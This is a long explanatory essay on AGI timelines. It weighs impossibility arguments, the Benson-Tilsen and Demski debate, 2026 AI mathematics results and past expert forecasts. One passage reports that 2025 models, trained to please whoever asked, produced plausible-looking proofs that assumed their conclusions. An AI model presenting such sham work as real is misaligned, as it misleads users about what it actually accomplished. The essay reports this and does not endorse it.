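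In the Perfect case a good program exists, so Ingenia's method would find one that beats guessing, while in the Chance case there is no such program to find. Testing takes reasonable time, since roughly a hundred million fresh strings would reveal an advantage of 0.01%. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so the method can't exist.

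Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that human-level AI within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely, and that any system that seems humanlike is a "decoy" that stricter tests will expose. Because Ingenia's conditions are much better than a real engineer's, they consider their result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, since a quick way to make and join the pieces would be a quick way to make the whole.

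### Data that no human would produce

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in step 2. The strings in Perfect-vs-Chance are unrelated to human behaviour. A method could be excellent at learning human behaviour but useless at learning arbitrary labelled strings, in which case the reduction would fail.

The reduction does work if AI-by-Learning means learning from any data that a fast program could generate. But then van Rooij and colleagues have proved only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Cryptographic functions are examples, because their designers want nobody to be able to work backwards from the output.

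Guerzhoy points out that nothing in the proof's mathematics depends on the pairs being situations and human behaviours. They could just as well be photographs and labels from ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures for testing image recognition. If the proof were sound, no machine could feasibly learn to label ImageNet, which neural networks had done by 2012, or even to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

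The argument from computational hardness mistakenly treats one case of a problem as if it were the hardest case. Protein folding is NP-hard in theory, yet AlphaFold predicts the structures of the proteins that biologists care about. A hardness theorem would be true whether human behaviour is a hard case or an easy one, so it is no evidence for either (its likelihood ratio is 1).

The journal that published van Rooij and her colleagues' proof has since published Guerzhoy's objection, and they don't appear to have published a reply. Guerzhoy takes van Rooij to think it significant that the proof doesn't allow completely arbitrary data, because a fast program must be able to generate them. Such a restriction can matter a great deal. Blanc, Koch and colleagues proved that a machine can learn one class of tasks quickly if an efficient process generates the data, but needs exponentially many examples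 if the data can come from anywhere. Van Rooij and colleagues already assume efficiently generated data, so that theorem doesn't refute theirs. But human behaviour is far more restricted than that. Chess players make legal moves and speakers mostly follow grammar, whereas a fast program can generate strings that break every rule.

Guerzhoy doubts that anyone can repair the proof easily. They would first have to define humanlike behaviour mathematically. They would also have to take into account that every learning method finds some patterns more easily than others, and that one might suit human behaviour as well as convolutional networks, which are designed for images, suit photographs.

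A sceptic could try to get round this by finding human behaviour that is as hard to predict as the strings. People can encrypt messages with pencil and paper, for example. If the training data contained only the encrypted messages, without the secret key, no machine could learn to predict them. But another person couldn't predict them either, so this doesn't stop a machine from matching human abilities.

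Guerzhoy has refuted the proof but, as he acknowledges, has not shown that its conclusion is false. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that existing systems fail even Ingenia's very low standard, which is hard to believe, since language models predict the next word a person wrote far more often than chance would allow. They would answer that this success won't last as situations get more complicated, a prediction people can test without a theorem.

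### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that for any consistent system of axioms and mechanical rules strong enough for arithmetic, one can construct a true statement about whole numbers that the system can't prove.

Penrose, a mathematical physicist, used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue against AI in *The Emperor's New Mind*. Suppose a program captured everything that human mathematicians can recognise as true. The program would amount to a set of axioms and rules, *F*. Gödel's method then yields a statement *G* that *F* can't prove. But a mathematician who understands the method can see that *G* is true, so the program didn't capture everything. Penrose concludes that no program could.

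As Guerzhoy describes it, Penrose allows that thinking may be a computational process in some sense, but one that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could carry out. He doesn't think this makes thought supernatural, so he looks for unusual physics in the brain.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already identified the main problem with arguments like this. Gödel's method shows only that if *F* is consistent, then *G* is true, and *F* can prove this conditional statement too. To assert *G* itself, the mathematician has to know that *F* is consistent. If *F* were a complete description of human mathematical ability, it would presumably be enormous, and nobody could check it for contradictions.

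In 1950, Turing gave another answer to the argument from Gödel's theorem. He pointed out that any particular machine has limits, but nobody had shown that people are free of them. Mathematicians make mistakes and sometimes contradict themselves. A program that copied them faithfully might also be inconsistent, and Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems.

Even if Penrose is right about mathematicians, it's not clear that his argument affects AGI, which has to do the cognitive tasks that people do. Those tasks rarely include recognising the Gödel statement of one's own mind. Lean, the proof-checking language, is a formal system with unprovable truths, yet AI has used it to settle problems that had been open for decades.

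### Brains as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith named their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and published a second edition in 2025. Smith's colleague at the University at Buffalo, William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reviewed the first edition and set out its argument in steps that come to roughly this:

1. AI is the use of mathematics to model what the human brain does.
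2. The human brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts how the brain will behave.
4. Nobody can model a complex system mathematically in a way that predicts its behaviour.
5. So nobody can engineer AGI.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex when averages over space and time lose information about it and what it does next depends on more than its last step or two. They think conversation is such a system. People choose and interpret their words according to what they intend at that moment, so there is no fixed distribution of conversations from which anyone could draw adequate training data.

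The best part of the argument is the point about training data. Past conversations may be a poor guide to new ones, however large the sample, because the world keeps changing. But people also learn only from the past, and they manage to hold conversations. Something must make up for the changing world, and Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that a machine can't have it. Modern language models can also base each new word on many thousands of earlier ones, not just the last one or two.

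Rapaport's main objection is to step 4. Landgrebe and Smith show at most that the kinds of mathematics people know today can't model complex systems. They don't prove that no other kind is possible, which their argument needs. As a small example of how easily people overlook possibilities, Rapaport adds three kinds of logic to the book's list of three that a computer can handle. AI researchers at his and Smith's own university had worked on one of them for some forty years.

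He also suspects that the argument is partly circular. If a complex system is one that nobody can model predictively, then calling the brain complex almost assumes the conclusion. The specialists whom Landgrebe and Smith cite for their definition disagree with them and describe complex systems as "algorithmic".

Step 3 is no stronger, because emulating something is different from simulating it. In Rapaport's terms, an emulation does the task in the same way as the original, perhaps down to the details of the algorithm, while a simulation produces the same results by any method. AGI needs only the results. There is also no standard brain to emulate. Human abilities vary, and a machine's abilities only have to fall within the human range.

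Landgrebe and Smith ask that self-driving cars have the kind of reliability that only mathematical proof could give. Rapaport replies that human drivers don't have it either, and that the sensible test is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents overall than human drivers do.

Meteorologists can't predict whether it will rain in a particular town three months from now, but they can simulate an atmosphere that produces realistic weather for years. Predicting what one person will say next Tuesday may be just as hopeless, but AGI doesn't require it. The unpredictability of human behavior is therefore a better objection to exact brain emulation than to AI in general.

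### What nature managed

An argument that human-level intelligence is out of reach must be consistent with the fact that nature produced it. Guerzhoy uses this fact to pose a dilemma for physicalists, who believe that everything is physical. The dilemma depends on whether P, the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, is the same as NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

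Suppose a physicalist thinks that P ≠ NP, and that this makes it intractable for any physical process to produce a creature with human-level language. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced such creatures. Guerzhoy says the physicalist must then accept either that P = NP or that humans are the result of an exponentially unlikely accident, which we can observe only because it produced us. He thinks doubting that P ≠ NP is clearly the better choice, because that doubt is unusual but respectable. A physicalist who simply assumes P ≠ NP while arguing about AI may therefore be begging the question.

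Finding a mind could be intractable and still have been within evolution's reach, because intractability is about how fast the work grows with the size of the problem, and evolution had to find one only once, at one size. Suppose, purely for illustration, that finding a mind takes 2^*m* steps for some number *m*. The 10^41 FLOP that Cotra credited to evolution would be enough for an *m* of about 136, but a laboratory with 10^27 FLOP could reach only about 90. Then P ≠ NP could be true and evolution could have produced humans without a fluke, yet AGI would still be well beyond any laboratory using that method.

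Van Rooij and colleagues could also reply that evolution solved an easier problem than Ingenia's, since it never had to learn from recordings of human behaviour. That would free their theorem from the dilemma, but it would considerably weaken their case against human-level AI, because if there is an easier route to a mind than learning from data, engineers might find it too.

An earlier paper by van Rooij and three co-authors, *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020), treated evolution as a randomised search and asked which kinds of mind it could find with reasonable resources. Some psychologists explain how people cope with hard problems by supposing that evolution equipped them with ready-made shortcuts. Van Rooij and her co-authors found that this only moves the hard work from the mind to evolution, and that no method could do that work reliably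 in a reasonable time. They also found that evolving a general-purpose problem solver was tractable. They didn't claim to know how such a mind then solves its hard problems, and they left open that other things might have prevented it from evolving. Still, if intractability didn't stop evolution from producing a general problem solver, a sceptic can't easily cite it against engineers who are trying to build one.

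### What a sound argument would have to specify

The logician Stewart Shapiro, whom Rapaport quotes, asks anyone who says that a machine could match a human to specify what sort of machine, what outputs and what sort of human they mean. Sceptics should likewise specify the task, the methods they are ruling out and the resources those methods may use. They also have to explain why the same argument doesn't rule out brains.

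In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that single-layer perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, can't compute certain simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is switched on.

| Argument | Task | Methods ruled out | Resources allowed | Why brains escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky and Papert | Certain precisely defined functions | Single-layer perceptrons | Unlimited training | Brains aren't single-layer perceptrons |
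| Van Rooij and colleagues | Human behaviour, though the proof is about arbitrary data | Every way of learning from samples | Time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n* | Running a mind may be easy even if finding one from data is hard |
| Penrose | Seeing that Gödel's statement is true | All ordinary programs | Unlimited | The brain uses physics that no program can reproduce |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Near-perfect emulation of human intelligence | Known kinds of mathematical model | Not stated | The brain isn't a machine |

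Penrose does surprisingly well by this standard. He is clear about the task, the methods and the resources, and he explains how brains could do what computers can't. But nobody has shown that people can do the task, or found the unusual physics his explanation needs. Van Rooij and colleagues are just as precise, but about a different task from the one they wanted to discuss. Landgrebe and Smith chose a task that AGI doesn't have to do.

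These arguments give a forecaster little reason to put the probability that human-level AI is impossible above Davidson's 10%. Nobody should expect a proof that it is possible, either. Guerzhoy thinks that if people ever build a machine with human-level language, they will probably do it before anyone proves that it is possible.

Minsky and Papert's theorem about the limits of single-layer neural networks is still true, but it didn't stop neural networks from advancing, because researchers added more layers. Forecasters can learn a lot about a method from a proof of its limits, but much less about the methods engineers will try next. The sceptical claims most useful for predicting when AGI will arrive are therefore likely to be narrow ones about the systems laboratories are building.

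## Claims that the present method will or will not be enough

*4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* (2025) distinguishes two ways the laboratories' present method could be enough. The systems it produces might become AGI if people keep improving them. Or they might never become AGI but become good enough at AI research to automate it, which could speed up the search for whatever was missing. Someone who doubts that AGI will come soon therefore has to doubt both.

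Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who both fear that advanced AI could kill everyone, debated whether the present method will be enough in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). They discussed a stronger milestone than AGI, roughly AI that can do almost anything better than people can. Demski had put the chance of it by 2030 at 50–60%. Benson-Tilsen put the chance that the laboratories' work would reach it by then below 4%, and later gave his usual figure as about 0.5–1%.

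### Steady progress and its ceiling

Demski rated the writing of GPT-2 in 2019 at about middle-school level, GPT-3 in 2020 at high-school level, and GPT-4 in 2023 at undergraduate level in every subject. He thought it would be an odd coincidence if such quick progress stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that there was an obvious reason for it to stop there, because the models learned from human writing. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

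Demski had a better argument, about what limits each kind of training:

- A model that trains only on text can at best match what people write in large quantities.
- Chat training, which arrived with ChatGPT in November 2022, rewards answers that people rate highly. People can often recognise a better answer than they could write, so the limit rises.
- Reasoning training, which arrived in September 2024, rewards answers that a computer can check. The limit is then whatever somebody can test, and people can test performance far above their own.

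The laboratories had changed their method twice in about two years when scaling alone wasn't improving the models fast enough, so Demski expected them to do it again.

A listener at an earlier live debate objected that this was a game of whack-a-mole, because however many shortcomings the sceptic names and the optimist suggests fixes for, there will always be another that nobody has thought of. Demski replied that researchers can try another training method when one fails, whereas they may not get another chance if a safety measure fails on a superintelligent AI.

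He also thought that AI could speed up research without being original. A professor's design for a mind might take generations of graduate students thirty years to build. If AI could turn everything ever published about AI into working code, people could try such designs in weeks, and he expected that seeing the results so quickly would give them better ideas.

### The ideas nobody has

Benson-Tilsen restated his own view in steps that come to roughly this:

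1. General intelligence probably requires several ideas about algorithms.
2. A computer doesn't contain those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge.
3. There is no strong evidence that people already have all or most of them.
4. So forecasters know little about how long the rest will take, and should spread their probability over a long period.

Demski accepted that some ideas were missing but expected them to be easier to find than Benson-Tilsen did. Benson-Tilsen thinks that most researchers never have such an idea and that a lucky one has a single idea in a lifetime.

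The disagreement is mostly about step 3, and whether success on familiar tasks is evidence about novel ones. Benson-Tilsen gave the example of someone who sees a carriage pulled by one horse, then two, four and eight, and wrongly concludes that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become enormously more powerful, but only because people invented engines. Similarly, he expects AI to keep improving, but mostly through new ideas.

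Demski compared AI progress to water rising exponentially behind a dam. The water was once an inch deep and is now several feet deep, so Demski thought it reasonable to worry about a flood even if nobody knows the height of the dam. Benson-Tilsen replied that the rise came from absorbing what humans had written, which laboratories could do only once. Demski thought the gains from this were still arriving and might set off another surge of progress by automating research.

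Benson-Tilsen also thinks that when a model does something impressive, people conclude only that the model is more intelligent than they had expected, but they should also conclude that the task needed less intelligence than they had thought. Demski agreed, but warned that a sceptic can always redefine creativity as whatever AI can't do yet.

By the end, Demski had lowered his estimate from 50% to about 30%. He reasoned that the laboratories had found a major change of method only about once every two years, so they would find one or two more before 2028–2030, when he expected them to run out of money for ever-larger training runs. Either those changes or scaling alone would have to produce an AI that could make major innovations, and he wasn't sure that either would.

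### "No blockers" and "we just need X"

Benson-Tilsen's earlier post, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), criticises several common arguments that AGI is near. One is that researchers have removed the old blockers, the specific missing abilities or ideas said to stand between present systems and AGI, so AGI could arrive at any time. He replies that a bridge doesn't hold weight merely because nothing stops it from doing so. Somebody has to design it, because most possible arrangements of steel would fall down.

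Kokotajlo answered that farmers bred better cattle for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was, and that this worked because nothing stopped it. Benson-Tilsen granted this, but pointed out that the farmers began with cattle. Evolution had already produced most of what the breeders needed, so they only had to choose among good animals. If AI researchers were modifying copies of human brains, he would expect AGI much sooner.

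Today's laboratories probably fall somewhere between the farmer and the bridge builder, because they start with an enormous store of text written by minds that evolution had already produced. Benson-Tilsen answers that people write down their conclusions and leave out most of the thinking. Mathematicians almost never record the false starts and discarded combinations that led to a proof, so a model can't learn them by reading. This is a good objection to training on text, but it is weaker against reinforcement learning, where a model makes its own false starts and training strengthens whatever led to a right answer.

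Benson-Tilsen also agrees that people can build things they don't understand. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins although nobody knows the rules by which they fold. The bridge analogy therefore shows only that "I can't see what would stop it" isn't a reason to expect success, not that researchers must understand intelligence before they can produce it.

Others say that "we just need X", where X might be memory, continual learning or self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself. Benson-Tilsen objects that having one version of X is very different from having the most powerful version. He compares the mistake to a politician reasoning that because something must be done, and a proposal is something, the proposal must be carried out. AlphaZero mastered chess and Go by self-play, for example. Children and evolving animals also learn by competing with others like themselves,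 but in far richer ways, and a program that plays board games doesn't reproduce all of that.

Sceptics can make the reverse mistake of assuming that AGI needs whatever today's models can't do. A missing ability is a serious objection only if it meets Kokotajlo's two conditions, that powerful AI needs it and that researchers won't find it soon.

A more careful argument is based on the growth of inputs to AI. Carl Shulman, who wrote about evolution with Bostrom, said in an interview that people were increasing the computation spent on machine learning four times as fast as they had for most of the history of AI. They were therefore passing through the possible requirements for AGI unusually quickly, so AGI was unusually likely in any given year. Benson-Tilsen accepts this reasoning if every necessary input is growing, but he thinks one of them, people thinking deeply and originally about intelligence,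 is growing much more slowly. Many new AI researchers work on variations of existing methods, and extra people don't help much when one idea depends on another.

Some people answer Benson-Tilsen with Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson". Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten programs with human knowledge built in. Benson-Tilsen agrees, but notes that somebody still has to invent the general methods.

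He is right that computation alone doesn't settle the matter. But the growth of effective compute described earlier came partly from better algorithms, so laboratories can evidently produce small ideas very quickly. Nobody has measured how quickly they can produce the large ideas Benson-Tilsen has in mind, or whether enough small ones could take their place.

### A blocker meets the events of 2026

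In 2025 both men agreed that language models did badly at truly novel work. Demski could use one as an interactive textbook on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and find no flaw in its explanations. But when he asked it to apply the same ideas in a slightly new way, it made basic mistakes. When asked to prove a new theorem, models usually wrote a plausible argument that assumed its conclusion. Newer versions made the same errors in ways that were harder to spot.

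In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon (quoted in Willison, 2025). He listed some likely obstacles, including long-term planning, unclear rewards and a lack of training data.

In February 2026 the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to have AI answer ten research-level questions, and models answered more than half, according to Quanta Magazine. That month Litt wrote that he had misjudged even the existing models (Marginal Revolution, *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). He had offered 3-to-1 odds against AI writing papers as good as the best human ones, and now expected to lose the bet. In March the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude had solved a problem he had been working on for weeks. He said he would have to revise his opinions about generative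 AI "one of these days" (Willison 2026).

In September OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluids with a $1 million prize, and in October it released hundreds more results. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function closely connected to the prime numbers all lie on one line. The proof was 17 million lines long in the programming language Lean, probably more than people had ever written in that language (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day.

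Almost nobody had expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. A week earlier, forecasters had put the date at 2035, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The one hint was that AI had already proved that the zeros lie at most 3/8 from the critical line, as Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. At dinner the night before the news, someone asked Aaronson whether a full proof was still several years off, and he warned them not to be sure.

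Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that with earlier results it was reasonable to ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That doubt doesn't apply to this problem, because it was the one people had most often proposed in advance as a warning sign.

These results refute the claim that systems built by the present method can't prove hard new theorems. They also support Demski's guess that the models of 2025 failed because training had taught them to please whoever asked, so they produced something that looked like a proof even when they didn't have one. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so it wouldn't accept such an answer.

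The sceptic Gary Marcus replied in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that AI had not produced the proof alone. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months, and Marcus thinks current AI could not have managed without him. This is a fair objection to the claim that the proof shows AGI has arrived, but it applies less to the autumn's other results. Writing for Quanta Magazine, Konstantin Kakaes contrasted Alpöge's months of work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

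Understanding AI reported that in 2025 Marcus had also argued that companies should concentrate on specialised tools such as AlphaFold instead of "one-size-fits-all" systems. Claude is one of the general systems he meant, so the proof is evidence against that advice.

### How far to move

To see how much a forecaster should learn from the proof, suppose that before November 2026 they had divided their belief among three possibilities and estimated, under each, the probability of an AI-assisted proof by the end of the year.

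| Possibility | Before | Chance of the proof if true | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present method is enough for AGI | 30% | 10% | 44% |
| It lacks ideas that both mathematics and AGI need | 35% | 1% | 5% |
| It lacks ideas that AGI needs but proving theorems doesn't | 35% | 10% | 51% |

The proof has almost eliminated one kind of scepticism. It has raised confidence in the present method, but also in the view that the missing ideas lie elsewhere, because the proof was equally likely under both views. This is a numerical example of a point Benson-Tilsen made that is now partly forgotten.

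A sceptic can use the last row only if they believed it beforehand. Someone who said in 2025 that AI would never prove deep theorems should have had most of their 70% in the middle row, even if they now say that theorems were never the point. They should therefore have moved much further towards thinking the present method is enough.

One reader of the exchange thought Benson-Tilsen had missed the strongest objection, that models were terrible at acting in the world. Claude had recently run a small vending business worse than a high-school student would have. The reader said in advance what would change their mind, and bet Kokotajlo that the length of tasks AI could complete would level off before 8 hours. *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* records when the reader began to expect to lose the bet. The reader conceded in 2026 and wrote that very short timelines now seemed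 more likely than not.

### What a sceptic can still hold

Benson-Tilsen also named his tests beforehand. In the 2025 exchange he listed three things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years:

- invent, on their own, many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as human ones
- do insightful science on their own
- perform as well as the models of the time after training on 300 times less data (he later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times)

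None of these is the same as proving a theorem, even a famous one. A reader later asked him whether AI's solutions to some of Erdős's problems had changed his mind. He answered that they had changed it very little and were hard to evaluate. He said he would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began taking concepts from the models' reasoning and building new theory on them.

Nobody knows yet whether the Riemann proof will eventually provide such concepts. Alpöge published no explanation in ordinary language. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and that the real figure was about 60,000.

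Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist whom Torres mentions, says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. That would fit a suggestion in the 2025 exchange that models might reach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from combining what people already know. Others are discussing what new ideas the proof might contain. If mathematicians find important new concepts in it, Benson-Tilsen's position will be much harder to defend.

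De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to give people insight, so the AI results don't really count as proofs. This may be a good account of what mathematicians want from their subject, but it doesn't help a forecaster much, because an AI that did AI research in a way nobody could follow would still change when AGI arrives.

The dispute about data is also unresolved. Demski cited the BabyLM challenge, in which researchers trained models on about as much language as a person hears and reads, and reached roughly the level of GPT-2. He took this to show that models don't fundamentally need so much data, and that a bigger effort might reach GPT-4's level. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed, since GPT-2 was much worse than the models they were discussing. Theorem proving doesn't help settle this, because mathematicians have written a great deal of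 mathematics and a computer can generate endless exercises.

Sceptics can also point to continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. Benson-Tilsen holds that a model's concepts are fixed once training stops, whereas a person's concepts grow and change as they meet new situations. He thinks even continued training of the usual kind wouldn't fix this, because models pick up new concepts too slowly. Demski expects models to get round much of the problem by working with more information at once and reasoning about it for longer. Progress on mathematics is weak evidence on this question, because Alpöge's months of guidance might have made up for something the model couldn't learn for itself, or might only have saved time.

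The clearest remaining gap is in tasks with no clear way to grade the result. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, complained that reinforcement learning judges thousands of words of reasoning by whether the final answer was right, which Understanding AI quotes him calling "sucking supervision through a straw". The method works best where answers are easy to check, as with Lean proofs. It might take ten years to see whether a business strategy had worked, and even then people would disagree about why.

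Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) describes a similar pattern in programming. The author expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have even odds of finishing some tasks that would take a person years or even decades, but only tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. The author also raised their estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

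Yudkowsky and the sceptics nearly agree on which tasks the present method can handle. He thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. He worries that making better AI is one of those things. If he is right, the tasks AI can't yet do may not matter much, because an AI that improves itself could learn them later.

The evidence that AI is speeding up research is mixed. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found that AI had sped up discovery in mathematics and in finding software vulnerabilities. It found no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, including ones for compressing text, playing chess and training small networks quickly, although an algorithm's speed is easy to test. Lifland and colleagues, however, calculated in November that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic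 by a factor of 1.7. The public record might lag behind what happens inside companies, or the gains there might come from work that these seven efforts don't involve.

### Counting the missing ideas

People who think something is missing rarely say how much. Karpathy, an exception, expected one major update to the way laboratories train models and then said "we need three or four or five more", which makes four to six in total.

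Benson-Tilsen suggested modelling the wait with Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for a given number of random events to happen. Suppose that *n* ideas are missing, that each can be found only after the one before, and that finding one takes τ years on average. The chance of having them all within *t* years is

1 − e^(−*x*) × (1 + *x* + *x*²/2! + … + *x*^(*n*−1)/(*n*−1)!), where *x* = *t*/τ

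If ideas arrive once every five years on average, *x* is 2 for a ten-year period. If two ideas are missing, the chance of finding both in that time is 1 − 0.135 × 3, or 59%. The table also shows the chances if ideas arrive every two years, which is about how often the laboratories had changed their method when Demski was writing. In the last column, each idea takes five years on average, but people can look for all of them at once.

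| Ideas missing | One every five years | One every two years | Five years each, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 99% | 86% |
| 2 | 59% | 96% | 75% |
| 3 | 32% | 88% | 65% |
| 4 | 14% | 73% | 56% |
| 5 | 5% | 56% | 48% |
| 6 | under 2% | 38% | 42% |

The claim that a few ideas are missing is therefore compatible with almost any forecast. Karpathy's four to six updates have a 2% to 14% chance of arriving within ten years at the slower pace, and a 38% to 73% chance at the faster one. The right pace depends largely on what counts as an idea. If the missing ideas resemble chat training and reasoning training, two years per idea is a sensible guess. If they are the kind that most researchers never have, even five years per idea may be too short.

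Help from AI makes a large difference when several ideas are missing. Benson-Tilsen thought automating the hard work of research was unlikely to speed up the search for the important ideas by much more than a factor of two. But if researchers find one idea every five years on average, doubling that pace would raise the chance of finding three within ten years from 32% to 76%, and of finding six from under 2% to 21%. His better argument is that the laboratories aren't looking for these ideas, in which case working faster wouldn't help.

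Nobody knows how many ideas are missing, so a forecaster should spread their belief over several numbers. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance each to zero, one, two, three and six missing ideas, and expects one to be found every five years on average. Suppose also that if none is missing, further scaling produces AGI by the end of 2030. The chance of AGI by then is 36%. Assuming that exactly two ideas are missing, which is close to the mean of 2.4, would give only 19%.

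More than half of that 36% comes from the possibility that the present method is missing nothing. This helps to explain why Demski's yearly probability fell sharply after 2030, which had puzzled Benson-Tilsen. If 2030 passes without AGI, that possibility is ruled out, and in this example the chance of AGI in the following year drops to about 6%, compared with an average of about 10% a year until then. The slowdown in spending that Demski expects would lower it further.

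## What past confident predictions teach

Sceptics about AGI like to quote the AI pioneers who promised thinking machines by about 1980, while optimists quote the scientists who said that nobody would fly or get useful power from atoms. The table lists seven of the best-known claims.

| Who and when | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, AI pioneer, 1957 | Within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion | The computer Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
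| Herbert Simon, 1960 | Machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | They weren't in 1980 and aren't now |
| Marvin Minsky, AI pioneer, 1967 | Within a generation, "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved" | It was still far from solved in the 1990s |
| Wilbur Wright, 1901 | "Man would not fly for fifty years" | He and his brother flew in 1903 |
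| Simon Newcomb, astronomer, October 1903 | Flight might be "one of that great class of problems with which man can never cope" | The Wrights flew eight weeks later |
| Ernest Rutherford, physicist, September 1933 | Anyone looking to atoms for a source of power was "talking moonshine" | Fermi's team ran a chain reaction in 1942 |
| Hubert Dreyfus, philosopher, 1965 | No chess program could yet play even as well as an amateur | A program beat Dreyfus himself in 1967 |

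### The claims in context

Books usually date Simon's second claim to 1965, when he reprinted it. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many early AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon said that people would keep their advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI. The context makes the claim more modest, but it was still wrong, because Simon said that machines would be technically capable of all this work by 1980.

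In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. This was the most extravagant forecast of the period, but he may never have made it; he denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The reporter also gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald and described watching a robot hurry from office to office, although one of its builders said that nobody had demonstrated anything for the reporter. Minsky later recalled agreeing at the time with John McCarthy's joke that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years.

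The sceptics look better in context too. Newcomb was asking what people could do with the materials and forces they already knew. Two years earlier he had written that a useful flying machine would need "some new metal or some new force", though it needed neither. Wilbur Wright's remark survives only because he recounted it at his own expense in a 1908 speech, and his brother Orville remembered the figure as a thousand years. Wilbur made the remark on the way home from a disappointing summer of glider tests, when he probably knew as much about flying as anyone alive and was two years from success.

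Rutherford was right about the methods physicists had in 1933. Firing particles at atoms one at a time was a hopeless way to produce power, because nearly all the particles missed. But he hadn't thought of a reaction in which each split atom sets off others. The physicist Leo Szilard, annoyed by a newspaper report of the speech, thought of one within weeks.

Dreyfus's remark on chess described the programs of 1965, but people repeated it as a claim that computers would never play well. His main argument was that people rely on a sense of what matters in a situation, and that programs following explicit rules would not acquire one. Muehlhauser expected to agree with those who dismissed Dreyfus as badly informed, but after reading Dreyfus's report he judged its critique of 1960s methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a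 "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed in the style of the time, and that careless wording has held up least well.

Newcomb, Rutherford and Dreyfus were mostly right about the methods they knew. Their claims were wrong, or later sounded wrong, when people applied them to methods nobody had yet invented. The optimists instead saw programs prove simple theorems and play poor but legal chess, and wrongly assumed that more of the same work would solve harder problems.

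### Why famous mistakes are a bad sample

These seven claims are famous because they look foolish now, so a list like this is almost no evidence about how often experts are wrong. If experts in some field made 5,000 confident forecasts and 5% failed, someone compiling a chapter of blunders would have 250 to choose from. If 60% failed, they would have 3,000, but the ten funniest would look much the same. The list also can't show whether experts lean towards optimism or pessimism, because the compiler decides how many errors of each kind to include.

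The people who got it right are rarely quoted. In 1961 John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and admitted he was no expert on computers, argued in public with McCarthy and Minsky about how far machines would go. When Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, was more hopeful than Pierce about computers in general, but in 1963 he wrote that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. He also warned that people tend to extend trends in a straight line when technology grows exponentially, so their predictions are often too cautious. Both his forecast and his warning have held up well.

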